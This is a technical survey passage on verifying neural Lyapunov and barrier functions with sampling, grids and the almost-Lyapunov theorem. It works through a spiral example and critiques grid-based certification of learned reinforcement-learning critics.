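Several recent papers use conformal prediction, which ranks samples by a score. In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) train a model of a robot's motion together with a Lyapunov function and a barrier function. They retrain on counterexamples until a random search finds no more, then draw a separate set of states for the final test. Each state's score is its largest violation among five conditions, so a score of zero or less means that all five hold at that state. The theorem gives an upper bound on the score that holds, with a stated confidence, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of all states.

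This theorem's formula is the Clopper–Pearson bound written with a different function. Conformal prediction therefore gives the same answer as counting failures if the only question is whether the conditions hold. When there are violations, it also bounds how large most of them are. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses it this way to estimate the margin that a neural barrier function needs.

Binny and colleagues require at least 99% confidence that at least 99% of states are valid, and 459 samples without a violation would be enough for that. They write that within the learned safe set "safe navigation is formally guaranteed", but elsewhere they call the guarantee statistical, which is more accurate. Their two-dimensional workspace is a square with sides of length 2, so violations could fill a disc with a radius of 0.11 and still cover less than 1% of it.

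### From most states to all states

A Lipschitz constant can turn a bound on the volume of violations into a claim about every state. As in the grid proof, if V̇ has Lipschitz constant α and is below −m at every sample, no sample can lie within m/α of a violation. Let κ be the smallest share of the region that a ball of radius m/α can occupy. With ln(1/δ)/κ samples, the probability of missing such a ball around a violation is at most δ, so the tester can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that there are no violations. The survey also notes that the result no longer permits any violations but still carries a confidence level, because the samples are random.

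For the spiral example without its flaw, the ball has a radius of 0.0053. When the ball is centered on the edge of the ring, about half of it lies inside the ring, which makes κ about 0.003%. The tester needs about 110,000 random samples for 95% confidence. The earlier Lipschitz proof needed only about 29,000 regular grid points on the ring, and its conclusion was certain.

The ball's share of the region shrinks exponentially as the number of state variables grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially and this method loses the main advantage of random sampling. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) certifies barrier functions this way and acknowledges the exponential growth. It also suggests estimating the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from sampled pairs of states, but such an estimate can be too low, as it was on the spiral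 grid.

Rickard and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that uses Lipschitz constants. For a two-variable model of a motor, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples to certify with 99% confidence that every trajectory is safe. Their method needed 1,000 samples to show, with the same confidence, that at most 1% of trajectories are unsafe. For a four-variable system, they calculated that even 10¹⁹ samples would give the earlier method no useful confidence, while 1,000 samples were enough for their method to show that at most 2% of trajectories are unsafe.

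### What a small volume says about trajectories

The fraction of trajectories that meet a violation can be much larger than the fraction of the volume that violates. The disc in the spiral example covers 0.02% of the ring, but trajectories from about 0.6% of the ring pass through it. If the vector field had an attracting equilibrium inside the disc, some or all of those trajectories could end there. Liu and colleagues point out that the system can stay forever at a violating state where f is zero.

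A tester can estimate the share of affected trajectories by sampling whole trajectories instead of single states. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, scoring each trajectory by the sum of its violations. In the spiral example, about one trajectory in 17,000 passes through the growth set, compared with one state in 52 million. But each crossing lasts about 0.0001 units of time, so the tester must evaluate V̇ at roughly 2,000 points along each trajectory, and the total computation is similar to that of sampling single states. To account for the gaps between such points, *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) bounds how much the system's safety can differ between the sampled points and the complete trajectory.

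Even a violating volume of zero does not guarantee convergence. In the spiral example, we could replace the disc with a circular groove, so that λ falls linearly from 1 to 0 as |x| approaches 0.8 from either side. V̇ is then negative everywhere on the ring except on the circle |x| = 0.8, where it is zero. The circle has no area, so the violating share is zero and random samples have zero probability of landing on it. Yet every trajectory that starts outside the circle spirals towards it and never gets inside. A simulated run from the outer edge would reveal this, but no number of sampled states would.

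Testing V̇ < −V would reveal a wide groove, because the condition fails in a band around the circle. The band covers 16% of the ring if λ starts to fall at a distance of 0.05 from the circle, but only 0.016% if that distance is 0.00005. The narrower band is within the bound from 10,000 clean samples, and the trajectories still never reach the origin.

*Training with Hard Constraints* states that its bound on the probability of reaching a goal safely holds only if the conditions are also satisfied in the small set the samples may have missed.

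Boffi and colleagues remove this condition by assuming incremental stability, which limits how far apart two trajectories can move, based on how close they start. If the violating starting states have a small enough volume, every starting state not too close to the edge has a non-violating one nearby. The trajectories from these two states stay close together. V falls as required along the non-violating one, so it must fall almost as fast along the other. Boffi and colleagues use this to prove that a slightly weaker decrease condition holds everywhere that trajectories starting away from the edge go, except in a ball around the origin. The ball shrinks slowly as the violating share decreases. With six state variables, halving its radius takes about 4,000 times as many trajectories.

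Incremental stability is a strong assumption. The origin is itself a trajectory, so the assumption already implies that states starting near the origin stay near it, which is part of what a Lyapunov function is supposed to prove. The system with the groove does not satisfy the assumption, because two trajectories that start just inside and just outside the circle end up 0.8 apart. The theorem of Liu and colleagues does not need incremental stability, but it requires that the vector field is never zero on the region and that the volume of each violating piece stays within a limit, which depends on how sharply the field can change.

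## When do small violations leave convergence intact?

A system can converge even if its candidate Lyapunov function has violations, provided that every trajectory passes through them quickly. Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem for two situations. In the first, an engineer has a Lyapunov function for a model and wants to keep it when the real system differs slightly. In the second, the engineer can confirm the decrease condition on only part of the region because the full check takes too much computation. In both cases, V falls fast enough outside some set Ω, and the engineer has a bound on the size of Ω but may not know its shape. *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) later applied the theory to a learned function, on the condition that the violation region is small enough.

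### The theorem

The region is a ring c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, with c₁ positive so that the ring leaves out the equilibrium. V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, the ring is closed and bounded, and both f and the gradient of V are locally Lipschitz. Ω is the violation set for some positive a, so V̇ < −aV everywhere in the ring outside Ω. The theorem also assumes that

- f is not zero at any state in the ring;
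- the largest value of V̇ on the ring, called b, is below ac₁.

Under these assumptions there are positive constants ε̄, g and h with the following property. Take any ε below ε̄, and suppose that no component of Ω has a volume greater than ε. Then every trajectory that starts in the ring with

V(x(0)) < c₂ − hε^(1/n) − gε

keeps V at or below c₂ forever, and after some time T it satisfies

V(x(t)) ≤ c₁ + hε^(1/n) + gε.

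Here n is the number of state variables, and the same T works for all of these starting states.

This conclusion is weaker than Lyapunov's. Trajectories reach a set slightly larger than V ≤ c₁ and stay there, but the theorem doesn't determine what they do inside it. Proving convergence to the origin takes a separate argument, as it did for the hole in the grid proof. V may also rise temporarily on the way, though never more than gε above its starting value. In the 2018 preprint, Liu and colleagues also claimed that trajectories stay in the ring, but trajectories can leave through the inner edge, as they all do in the spiral example. The 2020 journal version correctly claims only that V stays at or below c₂.

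The size limit applies to each component separately, so the total volume of Ω can be much larger than ε̄. Liu and colleagues point out that the spiral example could have many discs like the one at (0.8, 0), centred on the circle |x| = 0.8. About 250 of them fit without overlapping. They would cover 4.9% of the ring, and the theorem would still apply. But if a narrow bridge joined two of the discs, they would form a single component with an area of about 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the threshold of 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ calculated below.

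### A tube inside the violation set

The proof starts from the fact that V̇ cannot change abruptly. If V is rising at some state, V̇ is also above −aV at all nearby states, so violating states surround the trajectory there.

To make this precise, choose a number η between 0 and 1 and consider the states where V̇ ≥ −ηaV. This inner set contains the growth set and lies within Ω. As before, let α be a Lipschitz constant for V̇ and M₁ the largest length of the gradient of V. If x is in the inner set and y is another state in the ring within a distance γ of x, then

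V̇(y) ≥ −ηaV(x) − αγ ≥ −ηaV(y) − (α + ηaM₁)γ.

The state y belongs to Ω if the right-hand side is at least −aV(y). Since V(y) is at least c₁, this holds whenever (α + ηaM₁)γ is at most (1 − η)ac₁. The largest radius that works is

γ = (1 − η)ac₁ / (α + ηaM₁).

While the trajectory is in the inner set, the ball of radius γ around its current point therefore lies inside Ω. Liu and colleagues use only the ball's cross-section perpendicular to the motion, which is a disc in three dimensions and a line segment of length 2γ in the plane. As the trajectory advances, this cross-section sweeps out a tube, which must fit inside one component of Ω.

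### Why the tube limits the time

If the tube does not overlap itself, its volume is the length of the path times A, the size of the cross-section, so a small component can contain only a short path. But a trajectory that curls up tightly could sweep the same states repeatedly and travel a long way inside a small component.

The lowest speed on the ring, ℓ, rules this out. Let L₁ be a Lipschitz constant for f. A trajectory's acceleration is at most L₁ times its speed, and its curvature is at most its acceleration divided by the square of its speed. The curvature is therefore at most L₁/ℓ, so no trajectory can turn more tightly than a circle of radius R = ℓ/L₁.

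Suppose γ is smaller than R. The quickest way for the tube to meet itself is for the trajectory to go almost all the way round such a circle, until the two ends of the arc are 2γ apart. That arc has length

2R(π − arcsin(γ/R)).

For curves in more than two dimensions, Liu and colleagues prove the same limit with two classical results, Fenchel's theorem on the total curvature of closed curves and Schur's theorem on how far apart the ends of a curve must be. A tube of this length has the volume

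ε₁ = 2AR(π − arcsin(γ/R)).

If every component of Ω is smaller than ε₁, none has room for the tube to grow long enough to overlap itself. The path inside the inner set is then at most ε/A long. Since the trajectory moves at a speed of at least ℓ, it leaves the inner set within time ε/(Aℓ).

### Why V falls on each visit

When a trajectory enters or leaves the inner set, V̇ equals −ηaV, which is at most −ηac₁. In between, V̇ may become positive, but it must rise from a negative value and fall back to one. If L₀ is the maximum speed on the ring, V̇ changes by at most αL₀ per unit of time along a trajectory, and it never exceeds b.

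Consider a visit of duration τ. If V̇ were equal to b throughout, V would gain bτ. The climb at the start and the descent at the end each reduce this gain by at least (b + ηac₁)²/(2αL₀), so the change in V over the visit is at most

bτ − (b + ηac₁)²/(αL₀).

This is negative if τ is below (b + ηac₁)²/(αL₀b). Since τ is at most ε/(Aℓ), it is enough for ε to be below

ε₂ = Aℓ(b + ηac₁)²/(αL₀b).

Some visits are too short for V̇ to climb to b at the fastest permitted rate and come back down. V also falls on those visits if b is below ηac₁. The theorem assumes that b is below ac₁, so some η close to 1 satisfies this condition. The volume threshold ε̄ is the smaller of ε₁ and ε₂.

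A trajectory that starts inside a violation skips the entry, so V can rise by up to gε/2, where g = b/(Aℓ), before the trajectory leaves. V can rise by the same amount during a visit that is still in progress at the time of interest. Together, these two cases account for the allowance of gε. All other visits lower V, and Liu and colleagues show that, apart from an offset of gε/2, V decays exponentially until the trajectory nears the inner edge. The guaranteed decay is slower when ε is larger. *On almost Lyapunov functions for non-vanishing vector fields* (2016), the conference paper that introduced the tube argument, describes this as a trade-off between the convergence rate and the size of the violations.

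The remaining term, hε^(1/n), keeps the tube inside the ring. The argument needs this because the constants α, M₁ and L₁ are valid only there. The term equals M₁ times the radius of a ball with volume ε, so a state whose V differs from both c₁ and c₂ by at least hε^(1/n) is at least that radius away from both edges. If the ball of radius γ around such a state crossed an edge, the part of it inside the ring would have a volume greater than ε and lie in a single component of Ω, which would contradict the size limit.

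### The numbers for the spiral example

On the ring 0.7 ≤ |x| ≤ 1 of the spiral example, c₁ is 0.49, M₁ is 2 and b is 0.0128. Liu and colleagues use α ≈ 186, L₁ = 90.78 and speeds between ℓ = 1.4 and L₀ = √5. They set a = 2 and η = 0.6. As noted earlier, a must be slightly below 2, but using a = 1.99, for example, shrinks both the violation set and the threshold by only about 1%.

The tube's radius is

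γ = 0.4 × 2 × 0.49 / (186 + 2.4) ≈ 0.0021,

about a fifth of the radius of the disc. The cross-section is A = 2γ ≈ 0.0042, and the tightest possible turn has a radius of R = 1.4/90.78 ≈ 0.0154. Substituting these values gives

ε₁ ≈ 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ and ε₂ ≈ 3.95 × 10⁻⁴.

The disc's area is π × 0.01² ≈ 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, which is below both, so the theorem applies. The disc takes up 81% of the permitted area.

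The published example contains two errors, which appear in both the preprint and the journal version. ε̄ is defined as the smaller of ε₁ and ε₂, but the example uses the larger. In two dimensions, h is by definition M₁/√π ≈ 1.13, which makes hε^(1/2) equal to 0.02, but the example uses M₁γ ≈ 0.0042 instead. The following table compares the printed results with values recalculated from the definitions.

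| Quantity | Published example | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Volume threshold ε̄ | 3.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Distance kept from the edges, in V | 0.0042 | 0.0200 |
| Largest temporary rise, gε | 0.00069 | 0.00069 |
| Starting states covered | V below 0.9951 | V below 0.9793 |
| Set that trajectories reach | \|x\| ≤ 0.7044 | \|x\| ≤ 0.7146 |

Neither slip affects the conclusion. The disc lies between |x| = 0.79 and |x| = 0.81, so V̇ is exactly −2V wherever V is above 0.9793 or below 0.5107. A trajectory that starts farther out moves inward until the theorem applies, and one that has reached |x| ≤ 0.7146 continues to the origin. The system therefore converges exponentially from every starting state, as Liu and colleagues state.

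The proof's bounds are loose. The tube bound allows a trajectory to spend up to 0.054 units of time in the inner set, but that set is a disc of radius 0.006, which the trajectory crosses in at most 0.0075. In the proof's worst case, V gains 0.00069 from a constant V̇ of b and loses 0.00087 to the climb and descent, for a net fall of 0.00018. On a trajectory through the centre of the disc, V falls by about 0.0028 during the visit. It rises only while the trajectory crosses the growth set, and by less than a millionth.

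For this system, a short calculation proves convergence without the theorem. In polar coordinates, the angle changes at a constant 2 radians per unit of time, whatever λ is, while |x| changes at the rate −λ|x|. The disc spans 0.025 radians as seen from the origin, so a trajectory leaves that sector within 0.0125 units of time. Even if λ were −0.01 throughout the sector, |x| would grow by only about 0.01% before shrinking at the normal rate again. This calculation uses the position of the disc and the exact form of f. The theorem requires only bounds on f, V and V̇ and the size of the largest component, so it applies even when the locations of the violations are unknown.

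### Choosing the decay rate

The rate a is a free choice, and lowering it shrinks the violation set. But it also lowers the threshold, because V̇ is then less negative at the edge of the inner set, where each visit starts and ends.

With a = 1 in the spiral example, the violation set has an area of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of the disc. The highest threshold that any η gives, with the other constants unchanged, is 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. The theorem therefore applies to this candidate with a just below 2 but not with a = 1, even though the violation set for a = 1 is contained in the one for a just below 2.

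The strict inequality is therefore useful for a reason unrelated to how fast the system needs to settle. A tester who checks only where V̇ is positive would find the growth set, which has an area of 3 × 10⁻⁸, but the theorem does not limit the volume of that set. The growth set corresponds to a = 0, which makes ac₁ zero, so no positive b can satisfy b < ac₁.

### Why the vector field must not vanish

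If V̇ is positive anywhere in a ring where it is mostly negative, it must pass through zero somewhere. At such a state, either f is perpendicular to the gradient of V and the trajectory keeps moving along a level curve, or f is zero and the state is a false equilibrium. Liu and colleagues rule out the second case by requiring f to be nonzero throughout the ring.

Removing the rotation from the spiral example shows how much damage a tiny violation can do without this condition. The system becomes

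ẋ₁ = −λx₁ and ẋ₂ = −λx₂,

with λ as before. V̇ is still −2λV, so V̇ has the same value at every state as in the original system. The violation set, the growth set and b are all unchanged, and a grid check of V̇ would give identical results for both systems.

Each trajectory now moves along a straight line through the origin, inwards where λ is positive and outwards where it is negative. On the circle of radius 0.0001 around (0.8, 0), λ is zero, so every state on that circle is a false equilibrium. A trajectory that reaches this circle's neighbourhood from the outer edge slows down and never gets past the arc on the side farther from the origin. States inside the circle, where λ is negative, move outwards to the same arc.

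The lines that meet the circle form a wedge about 0.00025 radians wide, so about one in 25,000 trajectories from the outer edge gets stuck. The starting states between the circle and the outer edge that get stuck cover an area of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 1,450 times the area of the region where V grows. Shrinking that region narrows the wedge but never removes it. Even if λ just touched zero at the single point (0.8, 0), so that V never grew anywhere, one line of starting states would still get stuck.

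The lowest speed ℓ and the radius R of the tightest turn are now both zero. Because R is zero, no tube is thin enough to satisfy γ < R, and the formulas give no positive threshold. Geometrically, a trajectory that has stopped sweeps out no volume, however long it stays in Ω.

The theorem may not apply when the rotation is slow, even though every trajectory still converges. At a quarter of the original speed, the calculation in polar coordinates still proves convergence, but ℓ drops to about 0.4 and R to about 0.005, so ε₁ is at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for any choice of η. The disc's area is 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, which is too large for the theorem to apply.

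### An earlier theorem without this condition

Liberzon, Ying and Zharnitsky (2014), in *On almost Lyapunov functions*, proved a first version that does not require f to be nonzero. It covers a whole sublevel set V ≤ c, including the origin, and limits the total volume of Ω instead of the volume of each component. Let ρ be the radius of a ball with volume ε. If the total volume of Ω is below ε, and ε is below a threshold, then along any trajectory that starts with V below c − 2M₁ρ, V never rises more than 2M₁ρ above its starting value. The trajectory eventually reaches a small set around the origin and remains close to it, and this set shrinks to the origin as ε goes to zero.

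The proof compares the given trajectory with a nearby one that avoids Ω. V falls steadily along the second trajectory, while the gap between the two can grow at a rate that depends on the Lipschitz constant of f. If Ω is small enough, the second trajectory starts so close to the first that V falls substantially before the gap is large enough to matter.

This conclusion looks stronger than that of the later theorem, which cannot establish convergence to the origin even when Ω is empty, because its ring excludes the origin. But Liu and colleagues report that they could not construct a nontrivial example in which V̇ is positive somewhere and Ω is still small enough for the 2014 theorem. For the spiral example, the 2014 procedure gives a threshold below the area of the disc, so it is inconclusive.

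False equilibria partly explain why the threshold is so low. The 2014 threshold depends on the Lipschitz constant of f, and Liu and colleagues observe that altering a vector field can create an unstable equilibrium away from the origin without increasing that constant. A trajectory that starts at the new equilibrium stays there, which contradicts the theorem's conclusion, so the threshold must be low enough to exclude every such alteration. Requiring f to be nonzero away from the origin excludes them directly, which allows a higher threshold.

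### Convergence to the origin from every state

Liu and colleagues also prove a global version by applying the ring theorem repeatedly. For any positive c, consider a trajectory that starts at V = 1.5c, in the middle of the ring c ≤ V ≤ 2c. If the components of Ω in the ring are small enough, the terms gε and hε^(1/n) are each below c/4, so V never exceeds 1.75c and eventually falls below 1.25c, five-sixths of its starting value. The argument then repeats with a smaller ring. After 26 rounds V has fallen by a factor of more than 100, and the rounds can continue indefinitely.

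For this to work, f and the gradient of V must be Lipschitz on the whole state space, and V must be at least k₀|x|² for some positive k₀. The ratio b/(ac) must stay below some fixed number less than 1 in all the rings. Finally, in each ring, the largest component must have a volume below the smallest of

K₁ℓⁿ, K₂c^((n−1)/2)ℓ and K₃c^(n/2),

where ℓ is the lowest speed in that ring and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are positive constants that do not depend on c. The system then converges to the origin from every starting state, and trajectories that start close to the origin stay close to it.

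The permitted volume shrinks towards the origin. Suppose V is quadratic and the speed is proportional to the distance from the origin, as in a linear system without other equilibria. All three limits and the volume of the ring are then proportional to c^(n/2). The share of its ring that a component may take up is therefore the same at every scale, but a violation of fixed size is too large once it is close enough to the origin. In two dimensions, halving the distance from the origin reduces the permitted area to a quarter.

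The global theorem requires no separate argument for a hole around the origin, but its conditions must hold in infinitely many rings. A finite number of samples cannot establish this without a further bound near the origin.

### How small is small enough?

Whether a violation is small enough depends on how sharply f changes as well as on the violation's volume, because ε̄ depends on that sharpness. A disc a tenth as wide would have a hundredth of the area. But if λ still fell to −0.01 at the centre, it would have to change ten times as steeply, which would make both the tube and the tightest turn about a tenth as wide. With L₁ taken from the earlier hand calculation, the original disc fills 70% of its permitted area. The narrower disc has an area of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ and a threshold of 5.0 × 10⁻⁶, so it fills 63% and is barely easier to tolerate despite being a hundred times smaller in area.

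Because of the same dependence, the theorem excludes the circular groove described earlier, which traps every trajectory outside the circle |x| = 0.8 even though the rotation keeps f nonzero there. If λ starts to fall at a distance w from the circle, the violation set when a is just below 2 is a band with an area of about 10w. The steepness of λ limits ε₁ to about 30w². Since w must be at most 0.1 for the groove to fit inside the ring, the band's area always exceeds ε₁, and the ratio of the area to this limit grows as the band narrows.

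The height of the violation matters as much as its width. In the spiral example, V rises at the centre of the disc at 1% of the rate at which it normally falls nearby. If λ were −0.02 instead of −0.01, V would rise there at 2% of that rate, and the threshold would drop to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. The theorem would no longer apply, although the system would still converge.

Without a bound b on V̇, a tester must assume that V̇ climbs at its fastest possible rate until halfway through each visit. V is then certain to fall only if the visit is shorter than 4ηac₁/(αL₀), which is 0.0057 in the spiral example. The tube bound of 0.054 is nearly ten times that limit. Liu and colleagues mention that they studied a version without b and found no example to which it applies.

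Liu and colleagues call ε̄ "rather conservative" and attribute this mainly to the tube's radius, γ. It is a coarse estimate of how large a ball fits inside Ω, since it assumes that V̇ falls at its steepest possible rate in every direction. The tube could also be wider where V̇ is higher, because those states are farther from the edge of Ω. They suggest letting the radius vary along the trajectory, but note that this makes it hard to convert the limit on the length of one path into a limit on the volume of Ω.

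Better constants remove some of the slack in the example without changing the theorem. The speed bound of 1.4 combines the smallest |x| with the smallest λ², which occur at different states, and the lowest speed on the ring is 1.565. With this speed, α = 136 from differentiating V̇ directly, and the hand-calculated L₁ of 84.1, the threshold rises from 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, twice the area of the disc. Liu and Liberzon's *On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs* limits the time spent in Ω instead of the volume of Ω, and its theorem covers a similar spiral with a disc ten times as wide.

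## Can the violations seen on a grid be shown to be small enough?

The almost Lyapunov theorem allows violations only if each component of the violating region has a volume below the threshold ε̄. Chang and Gao applied the theorem to neural networks. They plotted each network's violations on a grid and, where the violations were sparse, concluded that the theorem's conditions held. But they gave no value for ε̄ and no bound on the volume of any component.

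### A critic learned without a model

Chang and Gao use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a controller by trial and error, without a formula for f. The program repeats two steps. First, it runs the current controller, records the states visited, and trains a network V on them by minimising the empirical Lyapunov risk, with finite differences in place of V̇. They call this network a Lyapunov critic. It starts from random weights, and its structure does not guarantee that it is zero at the origin or positive elsewhere.

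Then the program improves the controller. The standard algorithm they build on, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), computes an advantage Â for each action, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. It makes actions with a high advantage more likely, in small steps. Chang and Gao replace Â with

(1 − β)Â + β min(0, −V̇),

where β is between 0 and 1. The second term is zero where V falls. Where V rises it is negative, so the controller becomes less likely to repeat the action. A new controller also changes f, and therefore V̇, so the program has to keep retraining the critic.

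### What the plots show

Chang and Gao propose testing a finished critic by dividing the state space into cells, sized according to the Lipschitz constant of V̇. They estimate V̇ at the centre of each cell and colour the cell grey if the decrease condition holds there and red if it fails. They compare four candidates for an inverted pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular velocity.

| Candidate | Controller | Violations | Conclusion drawn |
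|---|---|---|---|
| Self-learned critic | trained with this critic | a few red cells near the centre of a chosen sublevel set | conditions met |
| Critic from Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), an earlier method | trained with LAC | few far out, more near the origin | conditions met outside the innermost sublevel set |
| Network fitted to a finished controller | trained with PPO alone | many | no suitable region |
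| Quadratic function from the linearised pendulum | same as in the first row | too many | conditions not met |

The first and last candidates describe the same controller, so the difference between their plots comes entirely from the choice of V.

They also plot the critic for a quadrotor with twelve state variables that follows a horizontal path, and for a car with four (target speed, actual speed, and errors in angle and position). In both cases they draw a level set and report that the almost Lyapunov conditions hold inside it. For the quadrotor, they write that this "certifies stable behavior".

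### The plots against the theorem

Chang and Gao's version of the theorem omits the assumption that f is nonzero throughout the ring. It also requires V̇ < −aV on the part of Ω outside the ring, which is empty. This is a misprint for the part of the ring outside Ω.

The missing assumption matters most in the red cells, because any false equilibrium is a violating state. V̇ is zero there, so V̇ < −aV fails. Applying the theorem therefore requires showing that the system cannot stop at any violating state. This would be fairly easy for the pendulum, which can stop only where its angular velocity is zero, a single line on the plot. The motor's torque must never exactly balance gravity at a violating state on that line. If the controller pushed slightly too weakly near the top, the pendulum would come to rest at a small angle from upright, and violations would appear near the centre of the plot.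 The self-learned critic has violations there, but the plot does not show whether the pendulum stops at any of them.

It is also unclear which inequality the colours represent. Chang and Gao say that the plots show the sign of V̇, but they also say that grey cells satisfy V̇ < −aV. They give no value for a. If red means only that V̇ is positive, a false equilibrium would not be red. The red cells would then show the growth set, whose volume the theorem does not limit.

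The violations near the centre raise another difficulty, because the theorem applies to a ring between two levels of V, c₁ and c₂, and the blue curve marks only the outer one. If c₁ is high enough to leave out the red cells near the centre, the ring may contain no violations. In that case, provided the condition also holds between the grid points, Lyapunov's ordinary argument shows that trajectories reach the inner set, and the almost Lyapunov theorem isn't needed. Neither result determines what trajectories do inside the inner set, which for the pendulum contains the upright position. If c₁ is low enough to include the red cells, they count towards Ω. The largest value of V̇ must then be below a smaller bound, ac₁, and the tube radius γ is also smaller because it is proportional to c₁.

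For the car, the authors attribute their controller's success on a path not used in training to the region of attraction. The car's state consists partly of errors relative to the path, so those errors evolve differently on a path with different bends. A plot made for one path would not be enough to validate the condition on another.

Chang and Gao do not claim to have found true Lyapunov functions, which they say cannot be expected when the dynamics are unknown and V̇ is available only at sampled states. Without a model, they also have no direct way to bound the Lipschitz constants that ε̄ requires. Their simulations do support the controllers. In the sampled trajectories, both their method and LAC brought the pendulum upright without letting it fall, while controllers trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic, let it fall and then swung it back up. Their quadrotor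 controller tracked its path, but LAC failed to learn a working one. The plots are also useful for comparing candidates, since a critic with fewer violations gives the controller a more consistent training signal. Chang and Gao list validating the almost Lyapunov conditions as future work.

### How large is one red cell?

Suppose the grid divides the square from −1 to 1 on each axis into 100 × 100 cells, each with an area of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The threshold for the spiral example is 3.86 × 10⁻⁴, and the best choice of η raises it only to 3.93 × 10⁻⁴. A single red cell therefore exceeds the threshold if its whole area is counted as a violation.

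Sparse red cells do not prove that the violating components are small, or even that they are separate. The actual violation may be much smaller than the cell, but it may also be larger. If a cell is red and all its neighbours are grey, the violation could be a disc around the red centre with a radius just under 0.02, the distance to the next centre. Its area would be about 0.00126, more than three times the threshold. Two red cells separated by grey cells could also belong to one component, if a strip of violating states connects them by passing between the grey centres.

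The comparison gets worse with more state variables. The table below keeps the spiral example's constants but changes the number of variables to match the pendulum, the car and the quadrotor. The actual constants for those systems are unknown.

| State variables | Volume of one cell | Threshold with η = 0.6 | Threshold with the best η | Cell volume divided by best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
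| 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 29 |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 5.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 23 million |

The threshold falls this fast because it contains the volume of the tube's cross-section, which is proportional to γ^(n−1), and γ is only a few thousandths. For twelve variables, the grid would need about 2 × 10³¹ cells for a single cell to be as small as the best threshold.

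Loose constants also cause larger errors in high dimensions. The second of the two limits that define the threshold, ε₂, is roughly proportional to α^(−n). If the tester's bound on α is ten times too high, ε₂ falls by a factor of 100 with two variables, 10,000 with four and a trillion with twelve. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because bounds on α built from weight norms are often far too high.

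### From an area on a slice to a volume

The quadrotor plot shows only a slice of the twelve-dimensional state space, so the area of a red patch on it does not determine the volume of a component.

Suppose the slice shows one red disc of radius 0.01. The violation could be a twelve-dimensional ball with the same radius and centre, which has a volume of 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴. It could also depend only on the two plotted variables, and so occur for every value of the other ten between −1 and 1. Its volume would then be 0.32, more than 10²³ times as large, and the slice would look the same. Even the ball's volume is about 7,500 times the best threshold in the table.

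A slice can also misrepresent the number and size of the violating regions. A horseshoe-shaped region appears as two separate discs on a slice through its arms, and a large ball appears as a tiny disc on a slice that barely cuts into it. More slices can reveal such shapes, but they do not bound the volume of the violations.

### A grid argument that works

With a model of the system, a tester can turn the colouring of cells into a valid argument.

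1. Choose a, c₁ and c₂, and use the strict inequality V̇ < −aV in every cell.
2. Over the whole ring, bound the highest and lowest speeds, the Lipschitz constant of f, the length and Lipschitz constant of ∇V, and the largest value of V̇. The lowest speed must be positive.
3. Accept a cell only if V̇ + aV at its centre is below −(α + aM₁)r, where r is the distance from the centre to a corner. The inequality then holds throughout the cell.
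4. Group the remaining cells into clusters, counting cells as connected if they touch, even at a corner. Every component of Ω lies inside one of these clusters.
5. Check that the volume of the largest cluster is below ε̄.

In the two-dimensional spiral example, if a is just below 2, the margin outside the disc is almost zero, and no practical grid is fine enough for the cells there to pass. With a = 1.9, the margin there is 0.1V, which is at least 0.049. A grid spacing of 0.00036 is then fine enough, which takes about 31 million points over the square [−1, 1]². Every cell centred outside the disc passes, leaving about 2,400 cells inside it that do not, with a total area of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴.

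The tester also needs an upper bound on b, the largest value of V̇. The largest sampled value plus αr is one such bound, but it could be as high as 0.06, which would make the threshold too low. Splitting the few cells around the peak six more times lowers the bound to about 0.0135. With η = 0.63, the threshold is then 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, slightly more than the area of the cluster, so the theorem applies.

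This takes about 430 times as many points as the Lipschitz proof for the same ring without the flaw. Most of the extra points are outside the disc, where V̇ changes slowly and a local bound on its slope would allow much larger cells. But the test has to be precise near the flaw, because the cluster fills about 95% of the permitted area. Counting one extra layer of cells around the cluster would bring the total above the permitted area.

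The same procedure works in principle for a learned V, but Chang and Gao's program cannot observe the bounds in step 2. Without a formula, a tester would have to get them from physical knowledge of the system or assume them.

### Bounding the violations with random samples

Random samples can also bound the total volume of the violations, as Liu and colleagues suggest. If that total is below ε̄, every component's volume is too, so the tester does not need to identify the components.

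For the spiral example, the threshold of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴ is 0.0241% of the ring's area. To show with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the violations cover less than this, a tester would need ln(10⁶)/0.000241, or about 57,000, samples, all of which pass. But the disc violates the condition when a is just below 2. It covers 0.0196% of the ring, so on average about 11 of the 57,000 samples would land in it.

The tester then has to distinguish a true share of 0.0196% from a limit of 0.0241%. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, this takes about 2.6 million samples if the number of failures equals its expected value. Because that number varies randomly, the tester needs about 4.5 million samples for a 95% chance of success. The simplest form of the Chernoff bound would take about 3.5 billion.

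So many samples are needed mainly because the violations are close to the limit. The tighter constants mentioned earlier raise the threshold to 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, which reduces the number of samples needed at the expected failure count from 2.6 million to about 190,000. Working out better constants by hand therefore helps far more here than a faster computer would.

The theorem allows many separate violations if each is small enough, but random sampling estimates only their total area. If the ring contained two such discs, the theorem would still apply, but their total area would be 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, above the original threshold of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴. No number of samples could then show from the total area alone that the theorem applies.

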